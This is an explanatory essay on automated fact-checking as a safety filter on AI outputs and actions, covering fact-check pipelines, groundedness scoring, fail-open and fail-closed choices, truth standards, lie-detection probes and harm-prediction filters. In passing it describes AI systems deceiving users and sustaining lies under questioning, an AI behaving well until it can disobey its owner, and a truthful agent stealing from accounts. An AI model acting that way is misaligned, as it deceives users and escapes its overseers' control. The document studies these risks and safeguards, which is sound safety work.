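# The limits of automated fact verification as a safety filter on AI outputs and actions

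## How an automated fact-check works and how it becomes a filter

Automated fact-checking is software that finds the factual claims in a text, gathers evidence on each and returns a verdict. Researchers built it for journalism, where false stories spread faster than fact-checkers can check them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluently but are sometimes wrong, so a developer may also fact-check a model's answer before the user sees it. The fact-check becomes a truth filter when a bad verdict blocks the answer. It can also block an action, such as a payment that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) is about to make.

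People disagree about whether falsehood is a good sign of harm. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on what the checker does at each step and what happens when it finds no evidence.

### From an answer to a verdict

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the research into four tasks: detecting claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) proposes a similar pipeline for AI agents that read the web, with an extra step for judging sources.

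Suppose someone asks a chatbot about paracetamol and gets this answer: "Paracetamol is the drug that Americans call acetaminophen. It eases pain, lowers fever and is safe for healthy adults at up to eight grams a day. Every household should keep some in the cupboard." The second sentence is dangerous because the usual adult maximum is four grams in 24 hours, and an overdose can destroy the liver.

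The software first splits the sentences into claims that it can look up one at a time. The extractor drops the last sentence because it is advice and contains nothing to verify. The middle sentence holds three claims, and scoring them together is risky. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a compound claim can outweigh the evidence against the third, so that the whole claim is rated as supported. Here, the plentiful evidence that paracetamol eases pain and lowers fever could outweigh evidence against the dose. Splitting the answer properly yields four claims, so the dose is checked separately.

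Each claim also has to make sense outside its original sentence. "It" must become "paracetamol", and "healthy adults" must stay. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give an example of lost context. An extractor takes a sentence about John Smith supporting government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles and reduces it to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may then find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker marks the claim false although the original sentence was accurate. Their extractor, Claimify, adds missing context in square brackets. It also discards any sentence whose meaning readers would probably disagree on, even if other parts of that sentence are clear. This is sensible when the aim is to extract clear claims, but in a filter the discarded sentence reaches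 the user unchecked unless the developer has arranged otherwise.

A language model that rewrites claims as it extracts them may correct "eight grams" to "four grams", and the checker will then approve an answer that still contains the wrong amount. The extractor in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore has instructions to copy claims exactly, even if they look implausible. It also stops at ten claims, so any further claims in a long answer go unchecked.

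The next step is to choose which claims to check, since every search takes time and money. Schlichtkrull suggests that an agent could skip the full check where the stakes are low or the claim is almost certainly accurate, and notes that human fact-checkers often put the most harmful claims first. By that rule, the dose is checked before the American name. The ranking is already a rough judgement about harm, made before any claim has been checked.

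For each chosen claim, the checker writes search queries and collects documents. *Show Me the Work* (2025) cites a content analysis in which only 31% of the papers that set out to automate fact-checking included a method for retrieving evidence. The choice of queries can decide the verdict. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) describes SkillCheck, a checker whose language-model agents follow written procedures drawn from the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency AFP. The paper compares SkillCheck with an earlier system, DEFAME, on the claim that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. DEFAME found an order encouraging vaccination and a mandate for service members, and labelled the evidence conflicting. SkillCheck searched for Trump's statements and executive orders, found that authority over public health lies mainly with state and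 local governments, and correctly labelled the claim refuted.

The checker then needs to weigh the sources it finds. A search on paracetamol might return a health service's leaflet and a forum post by someone who took eight grams and felt fine. Automated fact-checking has not traditionally included source criticism, as Schlichtkrull notes, and a checker without it may give the post as much weight as the leaflet.

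The verdict is typically one of three labels: supported, refuted or not enough evidence. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims, adds a fourth, conflicting evidence, which also covers cherry-picking. Chen and colleagues write the whole process as

y = V(c, E(c))

where c is the claim, E(c) is the evidence that the search turned up for it, and V is the step that turns the two into a verdict y. The facts of the matter enter only through E(c). V can go wrong too, even with good evidence in hand. Both of their systems found that Amy Coney Barrett had shown a blank notepad at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing. DEFAME took this as support for a claim that she had also made a remark there about her seven children and stupid questions. SkillCheck found no source for the remark and correctly returned "refuted".

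The last step is the explanation, which for the paracetamol answer would cite the leaflet, give the four-gram limit and point to the phrase that conflicts with it.

### Checking against supplied documents

Searching the web for every claim is slow. SkillCheck, running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, took 51 seconds and cost about seven US cents per claim. Google designed the service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* to respond in under half a second, fast enough to run on every chatbot reply. The service is faster because it doesn't search. The developer supplies reference texts, which Google calls "facts", and the service scores how far they support the answer.

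This groundedness check tests whether an answer follows from the documents supplied with it, not whether the documents are true. If the developer's copy of the leaflet misprinted four grams as eight, the dangerous sentence would pass with a high score. A true statement can also fail if the documents don't support it. In an example from Cloud APIM's *Faithfulness (Hallucination detection)*, the supplied text gives the Eiffel Tower's city and date but not its height. An answer that correctly adds the height, 330 metres, has two supported statements out of three. It scores 0.66, below the threshold of 0.8, so the software rejects it.

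Scoring by the share of supported statements is also weak as a safety measure because it treats all statements as equally important. The paracetamol answer has three good claims out of four and scores 0.75. Adding six more true claims about paracetamol would raise the score to 0.9, well above Cloud APIM's threshold, even though the answer would still contain the lethal dose. Google's service is stricter within a sentence. It treats "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet", about the film *Titanic*, as unsupported because half of it is wrong, but its overall score is still roughly the fraction of claims that are supported. A developer who cares about the worst claim in an answer can request a separate score for each claim and use the lowest to decide whether to block the answer.

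### From a verdict to a block

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for putting rules around a language model, turns a groundedness check into a filter. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes the process. The developer switches the check on only for the messages that matter. A language model then receives the supplied evidence and the chatbot's answer, with instructions to reply yes if the evidence entails the answer and no if it does not. The toolkit converts the reply into a score between 0.0 (inaccurate) and 1.0 (accurate). If the score is below 0.5, the chatbot refuses to respond and stops.

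Changing the threshold does little to make this filter more or less cautious, because a yes or a no gives only the two extreme scores. NVIDIA uses a number to keep the rule consistent with other checkers, such as AlignScore, a smaller model that produces graded scores. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* gives the default refusal as "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." Someone who asked about paracetamol would not learn which sentence failed or what the right dose is.

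The developer decides what happens to an answer after a fact-check. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* describes a newer design in which a check returns "allow", "block" or "transform" (rewrite), and separate code determines what the user sees. Mintlify's *Retrieval Rails* reproduces a sample configuration in which the fact-check supplies only a score and the developer sets the cut-offs. This configuration blocks answers that score below 0.4 and shows answers that score between 0.4 and 0.6 with a warning that they are potentially inaccurate.

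The developer also has to choose what happens when the checker cannot decide. The filter can fail closed, blocking the answer, or fail open, letting it through. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails has done both. A checker that writes out long reasoning may reach its output limit before it gives a yes or a no. In that case NeMo Guardrails records a score of 0.0 and blocks the answer. NVIDIA added this rule because the scoring code would otherwise have accepted an empty reply. But in the code that Mintlify displayed in April 2026, an answer with no supplied documents passed automatically. If the AlignScore server could not be reached and the developer had set no fallback, the answer scored a perfect 1.0, with the code comment "Assume OK if we can't verify".

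NVIDIA has since closed some of these gaps. According to the *Release Notes* for version 0.24, answers streamed to the user piece by piece now fail closed when a check breaks down. For one outside scanning service, the operator can choose whether it fails open or closed.

Failing closed can block accurate text when "undecided" is an ordinary verdict, though it may be the safe choice when a checker crashes. Chen and colleagues describe a claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas, which the dataset labels as supported. DEFAME accepted estimates of 53 to 54% as close enough. SkillCheck's stricter procedures required statistics for 2020 itself, and when it did not find them, it returned "not enough evidence". Because of this added strictness, a filter that fails closed would block an accurate and harmless sentence.

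Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, measured a similar effect in a system that decides whether to release a small model's answers. They ran 200 examples twice, once with the retrieved passages available to the release check and once without. Removing the passages raised the share of blocked answers from 5.5% to 34.0% and cut correct decisions from 96.0% to 69.5%. Despite the extra blocking, the share of released answers that were faithful to the evidence, among those the system could check, was almost the same in both runs, at 95.8% and 95.5%.

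### What the filter catches and what it stops by mistake

A truth filter can fail in two ways. A missed harm is a harmful output or action that it lets through, and a false block is a harmless one that it stops. To catch a harmful output by design, the filter needs the harm to run through a false claim, it needs evidence that can settle the claim, and it needs the checker to mark the claim false. So, for a filter that fails open:

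share of harmful outputs caught = (share whose harm runs through a false claim) × (share of those claims that evidence can settle) × (share of those that the checker marks false)

Each share is measured only on the cases left over from the one before, so the shares multiply. The last share is lowered by failed searches, bad verdicts, and harmful claims that the extractor drops or rewrites.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the product shrinks. Suppose half of all harmful outputs do their harm through a false claim, evidence can settle 60% of those claims, and the checker marks 80% of the settleable ones false. The filter then catches 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24 of every 100 harmful outputs. Of the 76 it misses, 50 did not depend on a falsehood (accurate instructions for making a poison, for example), 20 depended on claims that evidence could not settle, and only 6 were missed because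 the checker made a mistake. A flawless checker would catch 30. Failing closed, which means blocking unsettled claims too, could catch another 20, but it would also block every harmless answer that contains such a claim. The formula leaves out harmful outputs caught by chance, such as poison instructions that happen to include a wrong date.

A filter's catch rate means little without a count of its false blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would miss no harm. Some false blocks come from wrong verdicts on true claims. A filter that fails closed also blocks true claims that the checker leaves undecided, like the one about Nigeria. Other false blocks come from correct verdicts on harmless falsehoods. If a user asks for a short story whose narrator insists that the moon is hollow, an accurate checker will mark the narrator's claim false. Better search and reasoning would prevent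 the false block on the Nigeria claim, but they wouldn't help with the story and might make a false block more likely, because a better checker would detect more of the narrator's false claims.

One view is that developers should still filter on truth, at least where a statement was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of its time could have recognised this. A second is that they should instead judge harm directly, either by asking a language model, as another NeMo rule does, or by using a model trained to estimate the probability that an output or action causes a specified harm. A third is that a fact-check should give people a warning or a correction with its evidence attached, and let them decide.

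## The case for filtering on truth

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) make a detailed case for holding AI systems to a standard of truth. They wrote when GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was one of the most capable language models. GPT-3 made many false statements, but they did little harm because few people trusted it and its statements served no particular goal. The paper is concerned with later systems whose statements would serve a goal. For example, a system rewarded in training only for sales will learn to make whatever claims sell, true or false, even if nobody intends it to deceive, and it can tailor those claims to millions of customers at once.

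Falsehoods can do harm whether or not people believe them. If an insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a patient that the policy doesn't cover an effective treatment, a patient who believes it may go without the treatment. People who have learned to distrust chatbots avoid that mistake, but they also disbelieve accurate answers because they can't tell them from false ones. A truth standard could make accurate answers more useful by making them easier to trust. A filter aimed only at harm would not make them easier to trust, since it would let harmless errors through.

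Evans and colleagues propose a standard, and a filter is only one way to apply it. Certifiers would test AI systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on disputed statements afterwards. They suggest that cheap software could check any suspicious statement first, leaving full investigations for hard cases. A truth filter runs that first check before the user sees the answer.

### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

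The standard is about truthfulness, which is different from honesty. For every statement S:

truthful: states(S) ⇒ is_true(S)

honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ is_true(S)

Whether an honest system is truthful depends on whether its beliefs are true. If a chatbot "believes" that eight grams of paracetamol a day is safe, it can honestly give dangerous advice.

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for several reasons. To check honesty, an evaluator must find out what a model believes, and a developer could evade the check by building a model whose beliefs nobody can identify. A system with many parts may also resemble a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be false. Finally, if training rewards both honesty and a profitable false claim, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the claim.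 An evaluator can compare a statement with the world without solving any of these problems.

They would like AI systems to be truthful in a broad sense, which includes being clear, admitting the limits of their knowledge and not using true statements to mislead. But they think this is too vague to enforce, so their standard requires only narrow truthfulness, which means not stating falsehoods. It disregards why the system made a statement and how the listener reacts, and it almost never requires the system to speak.

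Evaluators don't always know what is false, so the rule against falsehoods covers suspected falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood depends on the setting and on how confident the statement sounds. A claim that is probably true can still fail if it expresses far more certainty than the evidence supports.

It would also be unfair to penalise a system for an error it could not have detected. A suspected falsehood is a negligent falsehood only if an AI system of the time, with the information available, could have detected that it was unacceptably likely to be false. The system is compared with others of its time because a company could otherwise excuse its falsehoods by using a weak model.

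Evans and colleagues imagine a sales system claiming that a company's hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all similar systems would have given a more accurate answer or admitted ignorance. In another method, human evaluators and a panel of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1, and the statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. The standard rises as the benchmark systems improve.

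This is a sensible test of blame, but a safety filter is meant to prevent harm. Suppose a drug has a side effect that researchers won't discover until next year. A chatbot that calls the drug safe today is not negligent, but its answer may hurt someone as badly as a careless one would. A filter also has to decide within seconds, which is too soon for the evaluators' investigation, so it can use only the benchmark half of the test.

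The paper does deal with a weakness of the scoring methods described earlier, which let many true claims make up for one dangerous error. It suggests measuring how bad a false claim is as

(1 − accuracy)^a

where a larger a gives more weight to severe falsehoods. With a = 1, two half-true claims of accuracy 0.5 count as much as one outright lie. With a = 3, it takes eight.

### Judging statements by their truth or by their effects

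Evans and colleagues argue that a rule against only damaging falsehoods would be hard to enforce, even though damage is what people want to prevent. To show that a statement caused damage, an adjudicator would have to trace events long after someone made it. The rule would also miss indirect harms and victims who never discovered the deception. To judge truth, the adjudicator needs only the statement, its context and the evidence. With enough automation, the researchers argue, checking every challenged statement for truth could cost less than establishing harm. They guessed that it would take longer before judging the harm of each statement became cheap.

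The argument still works well for penalties after the event, because an adjudicator could only show that a chatbot's advice injured a particular patient by finding out what the patient read, believed and swallowed. It is much weaker for a filter, which acts before there are any effects to trace. Instead of checking truth, a filter can predict harm, and a language model can do that without the slow web searches that a fact-check needs. The guess that checking truth would take less work than judging harm has therefore not held up for filters, although a quick prediction may be inaccurate.

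Truth verdicts still have one advantage, which is that people can contest them. A developer who blocks the paracetamol answer can cite the leaflet's four-gram limit. A model's estimate that an answer has a 3% chance of injuring someone gives a user much less to examine.

### Monitoring statements and monitoring actions

Evans and colleagues also argue that statements are easier to monitor than actions, because statements in human language are a small and structured part of what an AI system can do. People are slow to learn new languages, so a system that talks to them has to use an existing one, which simple tools can read.

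The proposed monitor would start with software that picks out natural language from the rest of the system's output, using speech or text recognition where necessary. Older statistical methods would sort the statements by topic. Language models would then catch some falsehoods, such as those copied from known texts, and recognise facts taken from Wikipedia. Paid online workers would judge statements that make sense without much context.

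Actions are far more varied. The paper's examples include controlling a swarm of drones, managing a city's power grid and making all the trades for a high-frequency trading firm. These actions don't have to be understandable to people, so they can change quickly in ways that are hard to analyse. A simple monitor might detect drones attacking a city, but Evans and colleagues expect that detecting subtler dangers would often require a second sophisticated AI system to monitor the first.

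Most of this argument concerns finding and reading statements, which is the easy part. A simple program can find the sentence about paracetamol and classify it as medical, but deciding whether the sentence is true is hard. Evans and colleagues accept that their monitor could not judge truth reliably, and claim only that it would catch many severe violations.

In 2021 they could also assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. They expected this to change, and saw that evaluators would then have two bad options. Penalising every claim they could not verify would deny users the benefit of the system's better understanding, while accepting such claims would let the system lie freely. AI systems now outperform specialists on some questions, particularly in mathematics. Software can check a formal proof whoever wrote it, but most medical and economic claims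 have no equivalent check.

Statements and actions have also become harder to tell apart. AI agents now often act by writing text, such as commands, programs or payment instructions, that another capable model can read. This weakens the claim that actions are too varied to monitor, but it doesn't make them easier to fact-check, because a command to delete a folder, for example, is neither true nor false. And when AI systems exchange messages with each other, they can use forms of language that people would be slow to learn.

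### Exposing deception with follow-up questions

A narrowly truthful system can still mislead users with statements, or selections of statements, that are literally true but leave a false impression. Evans and colleagues hope that users can expose many of these misleading truths through truthfulness amplification, which means questioning a truthful system about what it has already said. A customer who hears a glowing description of an investment could ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind about it. A truthful system that had left out the main risk could not say no. It could refuse to answer, but that should make the customer suspicious.

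Some follow-up questions, such as whether the model chose a statement to persuade the user, are hard to check because only the model's internal workings could show the answer. Evans and colleagues therefore imagine a firm of auditors with a public record of judging whether conversations were misleading. The user would ask the model whether these auditors would object to the last three minutes of conversation. The answer would be a prediction about the auditors rather than a claim about the model's motives, so evaluators could check it against the auditors' past rulings.

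Follow-up questions can also reveal honest mistakes. If three questions each have an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer, the chance that all three answers are wrong is 0.1%. But real errors are rarely independent. For example, a model that has learned the wrong dose may repeat it however the user phrases the question.

The method depends on the system not telling a second lie to protect the first. Evans and colleagues suggest testing for this before release with software that asks follow-up questions whenever a system gives a false answer. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) reports that, among older models instructed to deceive, some usually kept up the deception when questioned further, while another rarely did.

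More recent research asks the follow-up question but doesn't rely on the model's reply. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as the model answers yes or no when asked whether it has just lied. The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of a set of ordinary responses. Its median balanced accuracy across the models was 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing would score 0.5. If the probe also flagged only 1% of honest answers in this test, a score of 0.82 means it caught about 65% of the lies. Asking the model whether it had been honest or truthful, instead of whether it had lied, lowered the median to 0.79.

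*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a dataset for lie detection with thirteen categories of follow-up question. Some are about confidence or sources, and others test whether the model is consistent. In one category, the question comes after one to three unrelated exchanges.

These probes make honesty easier to check than it was in 2021, which weakens one of the reasons for preferring truthfulness. But a probe for lies would pass a model that sincerely believed the wrong dose, whereas a fact-check might catch the error. A fact-checker, however, cannot use a web search to find out whether a chatbot misled someone a minute ago. If the chatbot denied it, the verdict would be "not enough evidence". A filter that blocks unverified claims would then block even a truthful denial, and one that allows them would let a lie through. Amplification therefore needs something besides an ordinary fact-checker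 to judge the answers.

### What a truthful system can still do

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that truthfulness does not make a system safe. They imagine an AI system whose goal is to maximise its owner's bank balance while remaining truthful. It could steal from other people's accounts without making a false statement. A system can also meet the standard of truthfulness by refusing to answer anything.

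Greater trust also carries a risk. People will rely on a trusted AI system for more important decisions, so the occasional falsehood that gets through may do more damage. Evans and colleagues still expect total harm to fall, but where the stakes are high they recommend further safety constraints or independent verification rather than a truth standard alone.

Some falsehoods are useful, such as a white lie or an undercover police officer's cover story. The paper proposes handling these with refusals to comment and tightly controlled exceptions. It would allow fiction if the system made clear that it was telling a story.

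Evans and colleagues also hope, more ambitiously, that truthful systems could reveal their own dangerous goals. Suppose an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop obeying its owner. The owner could ask whether it would ever knowingly do something the owner would disapprove of. A truthful system would have to admit that it would or refuse to answer. But a system might not understand itself well enough to know, and checking its answer might require the same tools for reading its internal workings that would reveal the problem directly. Evans and colleagues therefore say that truthfulness would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

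Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the chatbot Grok, made a bolder claim in March 2025: "Rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI." International Business Times' *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk For 'Exaggerated' Comments* (2025) reproduces the post. Taken literally, the claim is that truth is necessary for safety, not that it is enough. Musk had gone further in July 2023, when he predicted that a maximally curious AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

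The prediction is weak because an AI could be curious about people without caring about them, just as a scientist can be fascinated by an animal and still dissect it. Accurate answers also make a model more dangerous if it can help someone build a weapon. xAI itself did not rely on truth-seeking alone. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, although Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details of the results.

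### Who decides what is true

A truth standard gives power to whoever judges what is true. Evans and colleagues describe how a government could capture that power. Officials could appoint sympathetic judges to the body that rules on disputed statements, later judges could treat those rulings as precedent, and AI evaluators approved under the rulings would go on applying them. A mistaken consensus can also become entrenched without any political plan. They note that in mid-2020 a public health agency would have had difficulty getting an AI system to tell people that COVID-19 was airborne. A strict filter that followed official guidance at the time could have blocked that accurate warning.

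Automated fact-checking makes capture easier in one respect, because anyone who controls the list of permitted sources can change the verdict without altering the model that judges the claim.

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells US agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order presents this as a matter of reliability and does not claim that it makes AI safe. Truth-seeking models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Few people would object to those requirements, but the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI outputs. Trump described the target as "woke Marxist lunacy", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar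 "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order sets no list of approved facts and gives suppliers some freedom in how they comply. But a supplier that loses a contract for breaking these principles must pay to have its model removed, which gives it a reason to avoid answers that officials might consider ideological.

A 2026 dispute concerned companies outside government contracts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, argued in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that companies may deceive consumers if they steer AI outputs away from what consumers reasonably expect. This could apply even to a company trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the commission as reasoning that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim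 for truthful and accurate outputs.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argued that obeying laws meant to protect consumers is not deceptive. The two sides disagreed about who may decide that an output has become less truthful, and neither defended falsehood. Evans and colleagues feared that a government could capture the power to make that decision.

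The paper suggests several protections. AI systems should be free to express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, and evaluators should revisit their rulings as evidence changes. Having several evaluators would make it harder for one group to control them all, but it would also make it more likely that someone captures at least one. Decentralised bodies, perhaps modelled on Wikipedia, might be harder to capture.

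These protections suit an adjudicator better than a filter. Other people can read a published statement and challenge an adjudicator's ruling against it. But if a filter blocks an answer and shows only a standard refusal, the user can't challenge the decision because they don't know what the claim was.

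## The case for judging harm directly

If a stalker asks a chatbot where a former partner lives and the chatbot finds the right address, a truth filter would let the answer through. It would block a wrong address, although the wrong address would keep the former partner safer. Even a truth filter that never made an error would release working instructions for making a weapon, while blocking instructions with a mistake that may make the procedure fail.

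A harm filter instead estimates whether an output would do harm, and the output's truth is only one factor in that estimate.

### True information that does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information, either because the information itself causes harm or because it helps someone cause harm. The definition deliberately excludes harm from false information, which is the only kind a truth filter is designed to catch.

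Several of Bostrom's categories matter for AI outputs. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard can come from just learning that something is possible, because a capable person can work out the details. An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens someone who wants to hurt you. Bostrom's example is a burglar who knows where you keep your money and when you will be home.

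The stalker's request is a realistic example of an enemy hazard. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) drew 2,797 questions from victims' posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. Their list of eleven kinds of misused technology includes data brokers and people-search websites, which sell or display personal details.

A less obvious danger is an attention hazard, where drawing attention to information can cause harm even if it is already public. Someone who wants to do damage has many options and may not know which would work best, so pointing out an especially effective one can help them. A developer therefore can't assume that repeating published information is harmless. Fact-checking may even increase the risk, because a dangerous detail is easier to confirm the more widely it has been published, and a checker that shows its evidence would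 give the user a list of sources.

Harm filters, like fact filters, can backfire when they block an output. Bostrom notes that trying to hide an idea can advertise its value, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A user who is refused might likewise conclude that a line of questioning is worth pursuing elsewhere.

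Bostrom lists ways in which true information can do harm, but doesn't estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. The list therefore can't show how much harm a truth filter would miss.

### Whether accuracy makes a harmful answer worse

If accuracy makes dangerous instructions more dangerous, a good harm score should fall when someone adds errors to them. Many scores can't do this reliably because they don't measure accuracy. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) compares the criteria researchers give to language model judges, some of which cover only whether the content is unsafe, while others also cover its detail and accuracy. The rubric in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) has a judge rate how specific and how convincing the harmful content is. Fluent but made-up instructions could score highly on both.

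Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, tried to measure whether a harmful answer would actually work. They collected 2,400 hazardous questions from twelve fields and scored each answer as

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

where H is the severity of the hazard in the question, from 1 to 5, and R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E is executability, or how far someone could carry out the answer as written. N is net-new risk, meaning how much the answer adds to what a motivated person could easily find. Both run from 1 to 4.

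To rate executability, a language model searches for evidence, writes a ten-item checklist of what a working answer would need, and compares the answer with the list. An answer that fails any essential item can get only a low provisional rating, which a second model reviews. To rate net-new risk, the software extracts up to ten technical claims, searches for each one, and judges how hard it would be to find the pieces and put them together. Much of this resembles an automated fact-check, except that in the executability rating, matching the evidence counts against the answer.

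Li and colleagues then changed critical values in answers to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would no longer work. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, their harm score fell by 26.9%. When the same model judged harmfulness without the checklist and searches, its score fell by only 1.6%. Scores from three other methods fell by between 22% and 40%, but those methods were easier to mislead. Adding fake steps and citations raised the score from one of them by 36%, while the score from Li and colleagues rose by 1.4%.

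So accuracy does raise the harm score, if the scoring method can detect it. The formula limits how far the score can fall, which helps explain why it drops only 27% for instructions that no longer work. Tampering leaves H unchanged and need not affect N. If E falls from 4 to 1 while N stays at 2, the score only halves. This limit is partly reasonable, because a broken procedure may still carry an idea hazard if an expert could spot the wrong value and correct it.

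Evidence about people is more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. On eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, those with models were 4.16 times as accurate. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which describes a large randomised trial in a physical laboratory, warns that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate what models contribute to laboratory work. Participants with and without language models rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Correct text clearly helps people give correct answers, but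 it is much less certain how much it helps them do physical harm.

### Where the two filters disagree

Crossing truth with harm gives four kinds of output:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A former partner's home address, given to a stalker | "Paracetamol is the drug that Americans call acetaminophen" |
| **False** | "Paracetamol is safe for healthy adults at up to eight grams a day" | A short story's narrator insists that the moon is hollow |

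A truth filter blocks the false statements in the bottom row, and a harm filter blocks the harmful ones in the left-hand column. The two filters give the same result for both statements about paracetamol. The truth filter lets through the address, which is true but harmful, as well as true statements that someone selects to mislead. It also blocks the statement about the moon, which is false but harmless, and can block many others like it.

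The address belongs in the harmful column only because a stalker asked for it, and giving it to a courier would be harmless. A harm filter therefore has to assess an output together with its reader and situation, whereas a truth filter can usually assess the sentence alone. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how likely a particular user is to come to harm. Advice to take on major debt gets the highest rating if the user has no income.

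Tabassum and colleagues found the same problem in technical advice. Changing a password is normally sensible after someone breaks into an account, but it can alert an abuser who is watching the account and may respond violently. Destroying a hidden GPS tracker can destroy evidence. The researchers put 50 victims' questions to five chatbots in September 2025 and found this kind of damaging guidance in 19.6% of the answers. Their labels don't show how many of those answers were otherwise correct. Still, a truth filter would have little to check, because "change your password" is not a factual claim.

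### Predicting harm

Some developers already grade answers by their likely effects. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) trains a model to give the safe parts of an answer, and uses a reasoning model to grade the results on a four-level scale that combines the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm. When models trained this way failed, their answers tended to be less severe and less useful for causing harm.

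The best-developed proposal for a filter comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's proposed action would cause various harms, and blocking the action if the risk exceeded what people would tolerate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the mathematics. The central component is the Predictor, which can estimate the probability of any statement, including a statement that an action would cause harm.

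The design distinguishes the fact that someone claimed x from whether x is true. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The training data would record that the company announced this on a certain date, and the Predictor would estimate separately whether the product is safe. Similarly, a forum post about taking eight grams of paracetamol would be evidence that someone wrote the post, but only weak evidence about the dose.

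During training, the system has to consider the truth of x as one possible explanation for why someone claimed x. Bengio and colleagues expect it to favor facts over claims that are only repeated often, because one fact can explain many records. The toxicity of eight grams, for example, would help explain both leaflets in many languages and hospital reports of liver damage. This is an assumption about how training will turn out, and they say developers would need to test it. They also specify what the data-labeling step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

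To use the Predictor as a filter, a designer first specifies a harmful event, H. The Predictor then estimates the probability of H twice, once supposing that the system releases the answer and once supposing that it withholds it. Both estimates take account of the context, which can include earlier messages. The rule compares them in log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Δ = logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld)

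The system withholds the answer if Δ is at least as large as a threshold, α.

Suppose the stalker's former partner faces a 0.1% risk of assault if the chatbot says nothing and a 1% risk if it gives the address. The log-odds are ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −6.91 without the address and ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.60 with it. The gain is about 2.3, so a filter with a threshold of 2 would withhold the address. If a courier with a parcel asked instead, the two risks would be almost equal and the gain close to zero.

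Log-odds make the rule strict about rare events and more lenient about likely ones. A rise from 50% to 80% is a gain of only 1.4, so the same filter would release an answer that added 30 percentage points of risk. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 is a gain of 2.3, as large as in the stalking case, although the absolute risk stays tiny. The paper sets a floor under the probabilities to avoid infinite values, and a high enough floor would remove gains like this one. Which answers the filter blocks therefore depends heavily on the floor and threshold the designer chooses. The rule also doesn't account for how bad H is, so a rash and a death would presumably need to be treated as separate events with separate thresholds.

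Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each add 0.5 to the log-odds would all pass a threshold of 2, but together they would raise a risk from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment. They suggest that a system could divide a total risk budget among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

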